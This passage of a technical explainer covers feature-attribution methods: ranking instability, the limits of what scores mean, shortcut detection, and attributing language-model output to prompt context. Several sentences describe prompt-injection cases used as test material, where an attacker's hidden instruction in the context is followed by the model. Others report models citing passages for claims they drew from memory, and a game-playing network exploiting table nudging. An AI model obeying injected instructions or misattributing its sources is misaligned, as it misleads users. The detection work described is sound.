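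High correlation alone does not make the order of two features unstable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on breast cancer data with XGBoost, a library for boosted decision trees. Two measurements of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance. Their order had a flip rate of 48%, close to chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, had a flip rate of 2%. Part of the instability came from using different examples for each model. When all models had the same training and test data, the number of feature pairs with a flip rate above 10% fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

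Changing the seed also tests stability only if training involves some randomness. Without random sampling of rows or columns, XGBoost produced the same ranking for every seed. This probably explains why Thackshanaramana found perfect agreement between XGBoost models with different seeds in one experiment. The result suggests that the seeds had no effect, but it doesn't show that the ranking would stay the same after retraining on new data.

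To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value had a flip rate above 10%, meaning at least 3 of the 20 models ordered the pair differently from the rest. They found 52 unstable datasets (68%). The survey counted flips anywhere in the ranking, although the paper's introduction describes the result as the "most important feature" changing. Datasets with more features have more pairs that can flip, and the unstable share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the others.

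### Averaging over models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, called DASH, gives up completeness. It trains M models with different seeds, computes the average importance of each feature in each model, and then averages over the models. If two features are truly interchangeable, their expected averages are equal, and the ranking should report a tie. In practice the averages are never exactly equal, so a test decides whether the difference is large enough to trust:

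Z = |d| / (s / √M)

Here d is the mean difference between the two features' scores across the models, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. If Z is below 1.96, the features count as tied. For worst perimeter and worst area, d is about 0.15 times s, so with 25 models Z is about 0.75 and the two features count as tied.

On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. For the features worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with 50, but they had only 50 models, so they could compute only one average and had no other to compare it with. Their formula suggests that about 120 models would bring the rate down to 5%. A tie therefore means that the averaged scores do not establish which feature ranks higher, and averaging more models may reveal a small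 real difference.

The averaged ranking describes what the training procedure tends to produce. An engineer debugging one deployed model needs that model's own scores, and Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting them with a warning about instability. The model's exact scores do not change unless someone retrains it.

### What carries over to single predictions

The three-step argument also works for one input. If two equally good models order j and k differently for the same applicant, no ranking for that applicant can be stable, complete and faithful to both models. The 68% figure does not apply to single inputs, because it counts changes in average importance.

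Caraker and colleagues remark that explanations of single predictions should on average be at least as unstable as the overall ranking, but this depends on assumptions about how scores vary between models and examples. An individual explanation can be more stable than the overall ranking. For example, with a baseline of zero, the models 0.7x1 + 0.3x2 and 0.3x1 + 0.7x2 rank the features differently on average. But for the input (0.3, 0.1), their scores are (0.21, 0.03) and (0.09, 0.07), so both rank x1 first.

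Direct measurements show that individual explanations can be unstable too. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, 25 models assessed loan applications that included five correlated kinds of income. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for the rejection would have depended on which model the lender used.

An engineer can check a particular case by training several models and comparing their scores for it. Thackshanaramana averages the rank correlations between all pairs of models. When this average was above 0.7 for four models, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when it was below 0.5. Apicella and colleagues recommend that anyone who averages attributions also report their spread, or how often each feature ranks among the top features. But an average over 25 models cannot replace the scores of the model that rejected an applicant,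 because the other 24 had no part in the decision.

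## What can be concluded from a score

SHAP scores only compare an input's actual values with a baseline. They don't measure what the model would predict if the input changed, but people often use attribution scores for this purpose. Günther and colleagues give the example of a doctor who reads a patient's SHAP scores as a guide to what would happen if someone acted on the highlighted feature.

### The sign of a score

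Even in a linear model, the sign of a score may not match the effect of raising the feature. Suppose a credit model gives income a weight of 2, an applicant's income is 3, and the baseline is the average income of 5. The score is 2 · (3 − 5) = −4, although a higher income would raise the output. The score is negative because the applicant's income lowers the output compared with an average income.

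In a linear model, the user can correct for this by checking which side of the baseline the feature is on. That doesn't work in general. For the alarm min(x1, x2) with the baseline (2, 0), integrated gradients gave the two readings scores of −0.5 and 1.5 at (1, 3). The second reading is above its baseline and has a large positive score, yet raising it further has no effect because the first reading is lower. The score of 1.5 describes the second reading's contribution to the change in output between the baseline and the input, and the model may respond differently beyond the input.

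### A score of zero

The library's introduction, Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, explains that a zero score means "no contribution from that particular feature". It demonstrates the methods on a small network with three features and three ReLU units. With the weights given there, the network's first output is

f(x) = 1 − 3 · ReLU(−4x1 − 3x2 − 2x3) − 2 · ReLU(x3 − x1) − ReLU(2x1 + 3x2 + 4x3)

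The second example input is about (0.69, 0.07, 0.87). With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give it the scores 0.0000, −0.2219 and −5.1991.

None of the features is negative, so the first ReLU unit is off and the last one is on. The feature x1 therefore affects the output along two paths. Through the last unit it lowers the output by 2x1. Through the middle unit it raises the output by 2x1, as long as x1 is below x3. The two effects cancel, which leaves

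f(x) = 1 − 3x2 − 6x3, if x1 is below x3

On the straight line from the baseline to the input, x1 stays below x3, so its slope is zero all the way and its score is zero. Once x1 rises above x3, however, the middle unit switches off and only the negative path remains:

f(x) = 1 − 2x1 − 3x2 − 4x3, if x1 is above x3

Each further unit of x1 then lowers the output by 2. If x1 rises from 0.69 to 1.87, the output falls by 2. A reader who took the zero to mean that x1 does not matter would not expect this.

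x1's score of zero also depends on the method. Shapley values with the same baseline are about (−0.69, −0.22, −4.51). x1 gets −0.69 because in half of the orders it is added before x3, when the middle unit is still off, and lowers the output by 1.38. Captum also shows a score of −0.39 for x1 from GradientShap, a version of expected gradients with added noise. That run used only four noisy samples, and a single sample with x1 above x3 could produce such a score.

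For integrated gradients, a zero score means that the feature's average slope along the path is zero or that the feature equals its baseline. For Shapley values, it means that the feature's contributions cancel out, which can happen even to a feature that determines the prediction, as in the example by Létoffé and colleagues. A feature that scores zero may therefore still affect the output, since the dummy axiom only requires that features that never affect the output score zero.

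### When scores are no better than guessing

These examples might be rare exceptions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general for a large family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. The user sees the scores but not the model, and follows some rule for answering yes or no. Two numbers measure how reliable the rule is:

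- Its *sensitivity* is the lowest probability that it answers "yes", over all possible models for which "yes" is correct. (This statistical term has nothing to do with slopes.)
- Its *specificity* is the lowest probability that it answers "no", over all possible models for which "no" is correct.

The theorem concerns attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. If the set of possible models is rich enough, no rule based on these methods' scores can have a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1. A perfect rule would reach 2. A user who ignores the scores and answers "yes" with probability q reaches 1, because the sensitivity is q and the specificity is 1 − q.

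"Rich enough" roughly means that the set includes piecewise linear functions with enough pieces to change slope near the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

One feature is enough to show how the construction works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − ½)

Both f and g output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But f is rising at the input, while g peaks at 1.5 at x = ½ and is falling by the time it reaches the input. Suppose a rule uses only the score to decide whether the output is rising at the input, and returns "yes" for a score of 1 with probability q. Its sensitivity is then at most q because of f, and its specificity is at most 1 − q because of g. A higher score doesn't make the rule more reliable, because a function can be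 1,000 above its baseline output at the input and still be falling there.

The argument extends to several features. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, integrated gradients and interventional SHAP score each feature by the change in its own function alone. Each function can change shape near the input without changing any of the scores.

The plain gradient is not complete, and it does distinguish f from g. Bilodeau and colleagues accordingly treat it as an exception for questions about sufficiently small changes. For larger changes it can fail too, as a third model shows:

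h(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1.01)

| Model | Complete score at x = 1 | Gradient at x = 1 | Output at x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| h | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |

The gradient of h correctly shows that the output is rising at 1, but the rise ends at 1.01.

### Experiments and repeated model runs

The theorem is about the worst case, and ordinary training might rarely produce models like g, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They tested whether scores could reveal how trained models respond to changes in the input, including whether a model depends on a spurious feature such as a watermark. Integrated gradients and SHAP were often close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did better in some cases.

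Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define exactly what they want to know, then test it by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. If the features are pixels, testing every combination of changes soon requires too many runs. Even with only two settings per pixel, ten pixels have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million.

A user who can accept a small risk of error needs fewer runs. If the model breaks the expected pattern for at least 1% of the changes in question, testing 300 randomly chosen changes has at least about a 95% chance of finding an exception (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), however many features there are. The test can still miss rarer exceptions.

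Scores remain useful here because a photograph has too many groups of ten pixels to test them all. An attribution takes far fewer runs to compute and can be used to choose which group to test. The theorem means this choice isn't guaranteed to be right, but a bad choice wastes only the runs needed to reject it.

### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem does not show that the scores are miscalculated, since x does account for the whole rise from 0 to 1 in both f and g in the example. The theorem also doesn't apply if the user knows enough about the model. For instance, if the user knows that the model is linear, g is ruled out, and a score of 1 with a baseline of 0 shows that the output rises with x. For SHAP, the theorem covers only the interventional version.

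*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on networks that score groups of features, describes the theorem as showing that linear models cannot capture very complex ones, and calls this unsurprising. The theorem is stronger than this description suggests, since g is not very complex. It has two ReLU units and a single bend between the baseline and the input. *Sum-of-Parts* proves a different result, that scores for single features fail even on some very simple functions, while scores for groups of features can succeed.

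Günther and colleagues ask the same question about SHAP scores as about gradients, and reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP scores rule out no behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. The interventional SHAP scores of an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can put any finite sample of other cases into boxes so small that they contain no such points. The predictions for the whole sample can then change without changing the scores.

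If the tree has at most K levels of splits, it has at most 2^K leaves, so it cannot give each case in a larger sample its own leaf. The scores therefore restrict the tree's behaviour.

The negative result holds even for models that add up separate functions, one per feature, if each function can be an arbitrarily deep tree. SHAP should work best on such models because they have no joint effects to divide among features. A score can therefore give a feature's share correctly without showing what the model does for the next applicant. Günther and colleagues extend their proof to any finite number of explanations, so explaining more cases doesn't solve the problem.

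Their criterion is strict because it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could make some behaviour improbable. They accept explanations as a heuristic for exploring data and debugging code. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend supplying more information along with the scores, such as a limit on the model's complexity.

### Recourse

*Recourse* means a change that a person could make to get a better decision, such as paying off a debt before applying for a loan again. Attributions are a poor guide to recourse because the largest negative score may belong to the applicant's age, or to a debt so large that paying off part of it would not change the decision.

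Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that no single attribution method can always point towards a change that achieves the desired prediction and also be robust, meaning that small changes in the input never cause large changes in the scores. Suppose a model approves applicants whose value x is at least 1 or at most −1, and an applicant can change x by no more than 1. At x = 0.5, only an increase can succeed, so the score should be positive. At x = −0.5, only a decrease can succeed, so the score should be negative. A score that changes continuously must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though a successful change exists. They also provide counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. One remedy they discuss is to allow several attributions for the same input, so that the applicant could see both directions.

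A *counterfactual* explanation addresses recourse more directly, by presenting a changed input that receives a different decision. Günther and colleagues point out that it may still reveal little about similar inputs. A complex model that would approve an applicant with an income of €42,000 might still refuse the same applicant at €43,000. The explanation is more informative if the counterfactual is the closest input with a different decision, because then every closer input must get the original decision. Practical search methods do not guarantee finding the closest one.

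Scores and counterfactuals can also be combined. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, 2024) starts with counterfactuals from existing methods and uses Shapley values to select which of their changes to keep. Across four datasets and twelve models, 26% to 45% of the original changes were enough to achieve the same effect. Running the model on the edited input shows whether the selected changes are sufficient.

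### The horse classifier

If an attribution method has the dummy property, as integrated gradients does, a non-zero score on a watermark shows that the model's output depends on those pixels for some inputs. Even a high score doesn't show that the prediction would change without the watermark. For example, an alarm might output the larger of two readings, here 1 and 1.01. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives them scores of 0 and 1.01, but removing the second reading lowers the output by only 0.01, because the alarm then outputs the first. Likewise, a model may use a watermark and still recognize the object without it.

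The best-known success of relevance maps involved a watermark, and the researchers also gathered evidence beyond the map. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that uses statistics of small image patches. They recognized horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

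The researchers computed relevance maps with LRP. For one photograph of a horse and rider, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the benchmark competition's organizers and participants had overlooked the tags for years, and that one heat map can be enough to reveal such a fault.

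Lapuschkin and colleagues then altered the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" became much weaker, which showed that it needed the tag for some of them. The network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The map had only suggested that this classifier relied on the tag, but these two tests justify that conclusion.

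Researchers call such a model a "Clever Hans" predictor. Hans was a horse in early 1900s Germany who seemed to do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was responding to his questioners' facial expressions, and failed when he could not see their faces.

The method also worked on a network that played a pinball video game. After long training, the relevance maps no longer highlighted the flippers, the levers that players use to hit the ball. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at the games and saw that the network kept the ball over a scoring switch by nudging the virtual table just gently enough to avoid a penalty. Its high score alone would not have revealed this strategy.

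### Shortcuts nobody suspected

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a watermark can test this without a heat map. Finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of is harder, and looking through thousands of maps is slow and unreliable. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which computes an LRP map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to the same size and groups similar ones for a person to inspect.

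For the horse pictures, SpRAy found four strategies. One group of maps highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other parts of the riding setting. The other two groups highlighted source tags, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that had seemed sound on horses. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software filled in the missing area by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use to recognise them. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the filling method strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

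In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended the search to ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes. They ranked the classes by how clearly their relevance maps fell into separate groups, so that people could start with the most suspicious ones. The candidates included watermarks on pictures of garbage trucks and cartons, and a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes.

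The grouping alone could not show which patterns were faults. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, while the third contained men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not be used to identify them. Someone has to judge what the model ought to use. Water may be reasonable evidence for "boat", for instance, but the Fisher vector classifier relied on it so heavily that it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

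To test how much the search misses, Anders and colleagues also checked by hand the 20 classes with the most clearly separated maps, the 20 with the least clearly separated maps, and 63 random ones. Clear separation was a strong sign of a shortcut, but some of the lowest-ranked classes also had shortcuts.

An experiment with planted shortcuts showed the same limit. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks to recognize handwritten digits, and for each network they gave a distinctive colour to about 20% of the images of one digit. They then coloured all the test images to see whether the network would mistake other digits for that one. For most of the networks that had clearly learned the shortcut, the relevance maps separated coloured from uncoloured images. But the network with coloured eights often mistook other coloured digits for eights, and the shortcut was not visible in its maps. Finding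 no shortcuts in relevance maps is therefore weak evidence that a model has none.

After finding a shortcut, Anders and colleagues could also try to remove it. One of their methods adds the watermark to training pictures of other classes and trains the model further, so that the watermark no longer indicates the answer. Another suppresses the watermark's signal inside the network without retraining the rest. With either method, researchers can further test the original hypothesis by measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

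### From the model to the world

Altering an input and running the model again tests a claim about the model, not whether the same change would have that effect in the world. The doctor in the example by Günther and colleagues needs to know both how the model would respond to a changed value and whether changing that value would help the patient.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half mildly ill. A drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60% among the severely ill and from 90% to 95% among the mildly ill. Doctors give it to 90% of the severely ill and 10% of the mildly ill. A model that knows only whether a patient received the drug will learn these recovery rates:

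with the drug: 0.9 · 60% + 0.1 · 95% = 63.5%

without the drug: 0.1 · 50% + 0.9 · 90% = 86%

With "no drug" as the baseline, the drug's score is 63.5 − 86 = −22.5 percentage points. This score is exactly right about the model. There is only one feature, so every complete method gives the same score, and changing the input to "no drug" does raise the predicted recovery rate to 86%. But a doctor who withheld the drug for this reason would harm patients in both groups, because the drug input is a sign of how ill a patient is, and withholding the drug does not make the patient less ill.

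Running the model again cannot reveal this mistake, because the model represents the hospital's records correctly. To find out what the drug does, researchers would have to compare patients who are equally ill, or assign the drug at random in a trial.

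## Attribution for text that a language model generates

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the input for the next step. A 200-token response therefore comes from 200 classifications, and for all but the first, the input includes the model's earlier output.

Attribution methods explain a single number, but a language model generates a passage of text. Changing the prompt may also change the passage, and there is no obvious way to divide the difference between two passages among the words of the prompt. The usual solution is to keep the original response fixed and measure how its probability changes when the prompt changes.

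### The probability of a fixed response

The probability of a response r to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(r | x) = Σj log P(rj | x, r1, …, rj−1)

Suppose a response has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and deleting a sentence from the prompt changes these to 0.1 and 0.4. The response's log-probability falls from log 0.2 = −1.61 to log 0.04 = −3.22, so the sentence has an ablation score of 1.61. The response is therefore e^1.61 = 5 times as probable with the sentence as without it.

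The sum also allows a separate score for each token. Here the first token accounts for all of the 1.61 and the second for none. Ablation, Shapley values and integrated gradients are all linear in the output, so a feature's scores for the individual tokens add up to its score for the response.

The sentence may have influenced the second token even though that token's score is 0. The second token's probability depends on the first token, which stays in place when the sentence is removed. If the first token already contains the relevant information from the sentence, removing the sentence may leave the second token's probability unchanged.

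Other targets are possible. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) investigates several ways of turning a text into a number. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to score tokens by their influence on a single logit, on the whole distribution over next tokens, or on the model's uncertainty.

### Segments and their replacements

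Single tokens often make poor features. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. A tokenizer may split "spending" into "sp" and "ending", and replacing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast" produces a town that does not exist. Using whole words and phrases as features avoids both problems. For questions about long documents, sentences or whole documents are more practical features because they require fewer model runs, but their scores cannot show which word mattered. Monteiro Paes and colleagues start with large segments, then divide them into smaller ones.

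A score's meaning depends on the baseline, which is whatever replaces the removed segment. Deleting "Palm Coast" tests the effect of naming a town at all, while replacing it with "Seattle" tests the effect of naming Palm Coast rather than Seattle. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a third option, which leaves the token's position open and uses the probability of the response given all the other tokens.

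### Captum's prompt templates

Miglani and colleagues added classes for language models to Captum in version 0.7. Their example prompt is "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", and the response to explain is "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The calculation has five steps:

1. The user writes a template with gaps and lists the segments that fill them: "Dave", "Palm Coast", "FL", "lawyer" and "His".
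2. The user gives each segment a replacement, such as "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her". Without one, Captum inserts an empty string, which would leave "Dave lives in , FL".
3. Captum represents the prompt as a row of switches, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The attribution method turns some of them off, and Captum writes out the resulting prompt.
4. The model computes the log-probability of each response token after this prompt. If the user has not supplied a response, Captum uses the one the model is most likely to give.
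5. The attribution method turns these numbers into scores for the whole response and into a matrix with one score for every pair of prompt segment and response token.

Turning off only the second switch gives "Dave lives in Seattle, FL", which is not a real place either. The user can put city and state on one switch, so they change together and get a joint score. Name and pronoun are another natural pair.

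Gradient methods cannot use the switches this way, so they work on each token's list of numbers instead. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, a copy of the release notes, version 0.8.0 added support for more gradient methods and let the ablation methods reuse stored intermediate results. The notes also announced plans to retire Captum Insights.

For their example, Miglani and colleagues used Shapley value sampling and drew the replacements at random from short lists. The table shows their scores for the three hobbies, rounded, with totals added:

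| Segment | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |
| Total | 3.13 | −1.76 | −1.30 | 0.07 |

By completeness, the five segments together make golf about e^3.13 = 23 times as probable as their replacements do, on (geometric) average. Palm Coast contributes most to this increase. But it lowers the probability of the other two hobbies, so its total for the three words is close to zero and hides these effects. "Lawyer" has the highest total.

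The model had already read "playing golf" when it reached "hiking", so the score of −0.88 shows only that Palm Coast makes hiking less likely as the next hobby after golf. It doesn't show whether the town makes the model less likely to mention hiking at all.

Miglani and colleagues noticed that "Dave" and "His" count towards golf and against cooking, which may reflect a bias about men. The size of this effect depends on the words that replace them. Their list of replacements paired "Sarah" with "Her" and "John" with "His". If Captum drew both pairs equally often, half of the draws left "His" unchanged, and always replacing it with "Her" would have doubled its expected scores.

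A feature can also be a whole example in the prompt. In a second test, Miglani and colleagues asked a model to classify a favourable film review and scored four correctly labelled sample reviews in the prompt. All four lowered the probability of the answer "Positive", and the one labelled "Positive" lowered it most.

The amount of computation depends mainly on how many versions of the prompt the model has to process. Ablation with d segments needs d + 1 runs, one for the original prompt and one for each removal, so the five-segment example takes 6. Shapley sampling starts with every segment replaced and restores them one at a time in a random order, which takes d runs per order plus one shared run for the starting point. With 25 orders, that makes 126 runs for five segments. Since each segment is either present or replaced, there are only 2^5 = 32 possible prompts if the replacements are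 fixed, so running them all and computing the values exactly would take fewer runs. For 100 sentences, ablation needs 101 runs and 25 random orders need 2,501, while an exact calculation would need an infeasible 2^100.

### ContextCite: fitting a line to the context

Many assistants answer questions from documents that the software has added to the prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) aims to find the parts of this context that caused the model to make a given statement. Those parts may not support the statement. For example, the model may write something false because it misread a sentence in the context.

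Their method, also called ContextCite, is a version of LIME:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep each source with probability ½, delete the others, and compute the probability p of the original statement. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
3. Convert each p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear fit better.
4. Fit a linear function of the switches with LASSO, a regression that penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. The weights are the scores.

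In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. An ordinary linear fit has no unique solution when there are fewer runs than weights, but LASSO can still work if only a few weights are nonzero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that deleting a source rarely changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. The assumption of few nonzero weights is riskier for a statement that draws on many sentences.

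The ContextCite paper measures faithfulness in two ways. One is the drop in the response's log-probability after the highest-scoring sources are deleted. The other, the *linear datamodeling score*, deletes sources at random several times, adds up the scores of the remaining sources each time, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the response's actual probabilities. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat ablation of single sources, gradients, attention weights and text similarity on three datasets and two models. Both measures suit ContextCite well because it also works by deleting sources. A more convincing test used cases with a known answer, in which an attacker had hidden an instruction in the context and the model had followed it. ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

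A linear fit cannot represent joint effects, which the sparse interaction methods in the section on Shapley values were designed to find.

### Long contexts and repeated information

Long contexts often contain the same fact twice. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks when a television series returns. One text in the context gives the date, and another, planted by an attacker, instructs the model to answer with the same date. Ablating either text leaves the other in place, so both score near zero, as with the alarm that outputs the larger of two readings. ContextCite's random deletions sometimes remove both texts. For the alarm with equal readings, a linear fit over all four combinations of kept and deleted readings gives each reading half the credit.

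Testing each text alone fails in the opposite case, when a conclusion depends on several texts together. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" together establish that Alice is taller than Charlie, but neither does so by itself.

Shapley values handle both cases but need many runs, so TracLLM narrows down the search. To find the five most important of 200 texts, it divides them into ten groups of 20, scores the groups, keeps the best five and splits each in half. It repeats this until single texts remain, which takes about six rounds. A text's contribution may show up only when a particular other text is present, so TracLLM averages only the largest contributions, such as the top 20%. The scores then no longer add up to the output. On one dataset of questions, TracLLM found 89% of the texts that an attacker had planted. *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that TracLLM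 still takes hundreds of seconds per response.

Other researchers keep ablation but reduce the computation it needs. *AttriBoT* (2024), for instance, can run the ablations on a smaller model, but it reports that smaller stand-ins give less faithful scores. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the prompt. For a permitted error ε, their algorithm needs a number of runs proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, and no algorithm with the same kind of model access can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof requires joint effects of many tokens to fade quickly. Each run also takes more computation than an ordinary one, because it computes higher derivatives. Even an accurate ablation score stays near zero when the context repeats itself.

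A model can also state a fact from memory even when the context contains it. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested for this by replacing a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asking the question again. If the model still gave the original answer, it must have relied on its training. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be tested, depending on the model. The rate also depends on how far the date is moved. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% for changes of two to five years and 16.3% for changes of more than a century.

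The four larger models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory. Ablating passages hardly helped to detect these claims. Its AUROC, the probability that a test ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages, was between 0.54 and 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed token with and without the context did better, averaging 0.79, but Abbas and colleagues consider even this too inaccurate to act on. Ablation can remove a passage but not the model's memory, so a passage can score near zero because the model ignored it, or because the model used it but would have given the same answer without it.

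### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Suppose a prompt mentions 3 boxes with 4 apples each, and the model writes "3 · 4 = 12" and then "12". If we delete the 3 from the prompt and keep the reasoning fixed, the answer "12" stays about as probable as before, so almost all the relevance is assigned to the written step rather than the prompt.

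One remedy is to trace influence back through the reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* scores each generated sentence against everything before it, drops the negative scores and scales the rest to add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path back to the prompt and adds up the products for each prompt sentence. Suppose an answer's scores are 0.2 for prompt sentence A and 0.8 for a reasoning step, and the step's scores are 0.5 each for A and B. Then A gets 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.6, and B gets 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4, whereas direct scoring would have given B 0.

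The researchers tested this on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. For Llama 3 8B with ablation scores, following the paths raised this proportion from 26% to 44%, which is still less than half. Dropping negative scores also hides any sentence that made the answer less likely.

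The same loss occurs in long conversations with AI agents, where a fact may pass through several turns. In *Tokengeist* (2026), direct scoring gave non-zero scores to fewer than 20% of the true source turns two steps back, while tracing the sources turn by turn did so for more than 50% at every distance. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) found that even one step of this tracing improves faithfulness.

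*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) scores the influence of every reasoning step on every later step. Its method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence or step at a time and records the average log-probability per token of everything that follows. A single run gives the effect of a deletion on all later steps, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of steps. To test the scores, the researchers deleted up to 20% of the earlier steps in score order and measured the area under the curve of the drop in log-probability. The table gives the results on school mathematics problems. Higher is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

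| Reasoning model | AttriCoT | Thought Anchors | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | 231 | 196 | 107 |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 217 | 182 | 118 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 139 | 123 | 61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 167 | 161 | 67 |

Thought Anchors, an earlier method, also masks one sentence at a time but measures how far the whole distribution over next tokens shifts. AttriCoT measures the same quantity as the test, which probably explains part of its lead. The last column shows the results of asking the reasoning model itself to rank the steps by importance, using the better of two prompts.

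### Attribution graphs over internal features

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the name "attribution graph" for a different method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues presented in *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025. Its graphs connect the prompt to the output through *internal features*, which are patterns of activity inside the model that often have a recognizable meaning. For example, a feature might be active whenever the text is about Texas.

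To find internal features, the researchers train a substitute for those parts of the network that process each token separately. Only a few of the substitute's units are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret. For a given prompt, the method keeps the attention weights and the scaling in the normalization layers at their actual values, and adds an error term for whatever the substitute gets wrong. The effect of one internal feature on the next is then linear, so its contribution is its activity ai times a weight wij:

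input to feature j = Σi ai · wij + contributions from tokens, error terms and constants

The contributions add up exactly, as in a linear model. Relevance propagation uses the same products but merges them into one score per input feature, whereas an attribution graph keeps the intermediate stages.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Scores for the words would presumably highlight "capital" and "Dallas", but they could not show whether the model first identified the state or had memorized the answer. The graph showed a path from "Dallas" through internal features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which confirmed that it used the intermediate step.

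The attribution is exact only for the substitute with its error terms, and the substitute may reach the same result in a different way from the original model. Large error terms leave much of the calculation unexplained. Fixing the attention weights also leaves out why the model attended to "Dallas", a limitation that CP-LRP shares and AttnLRP tries to overcome. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers began to address this limitation by breaking down attention scores into contributions from pairs of internal features. In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

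### Attention weights

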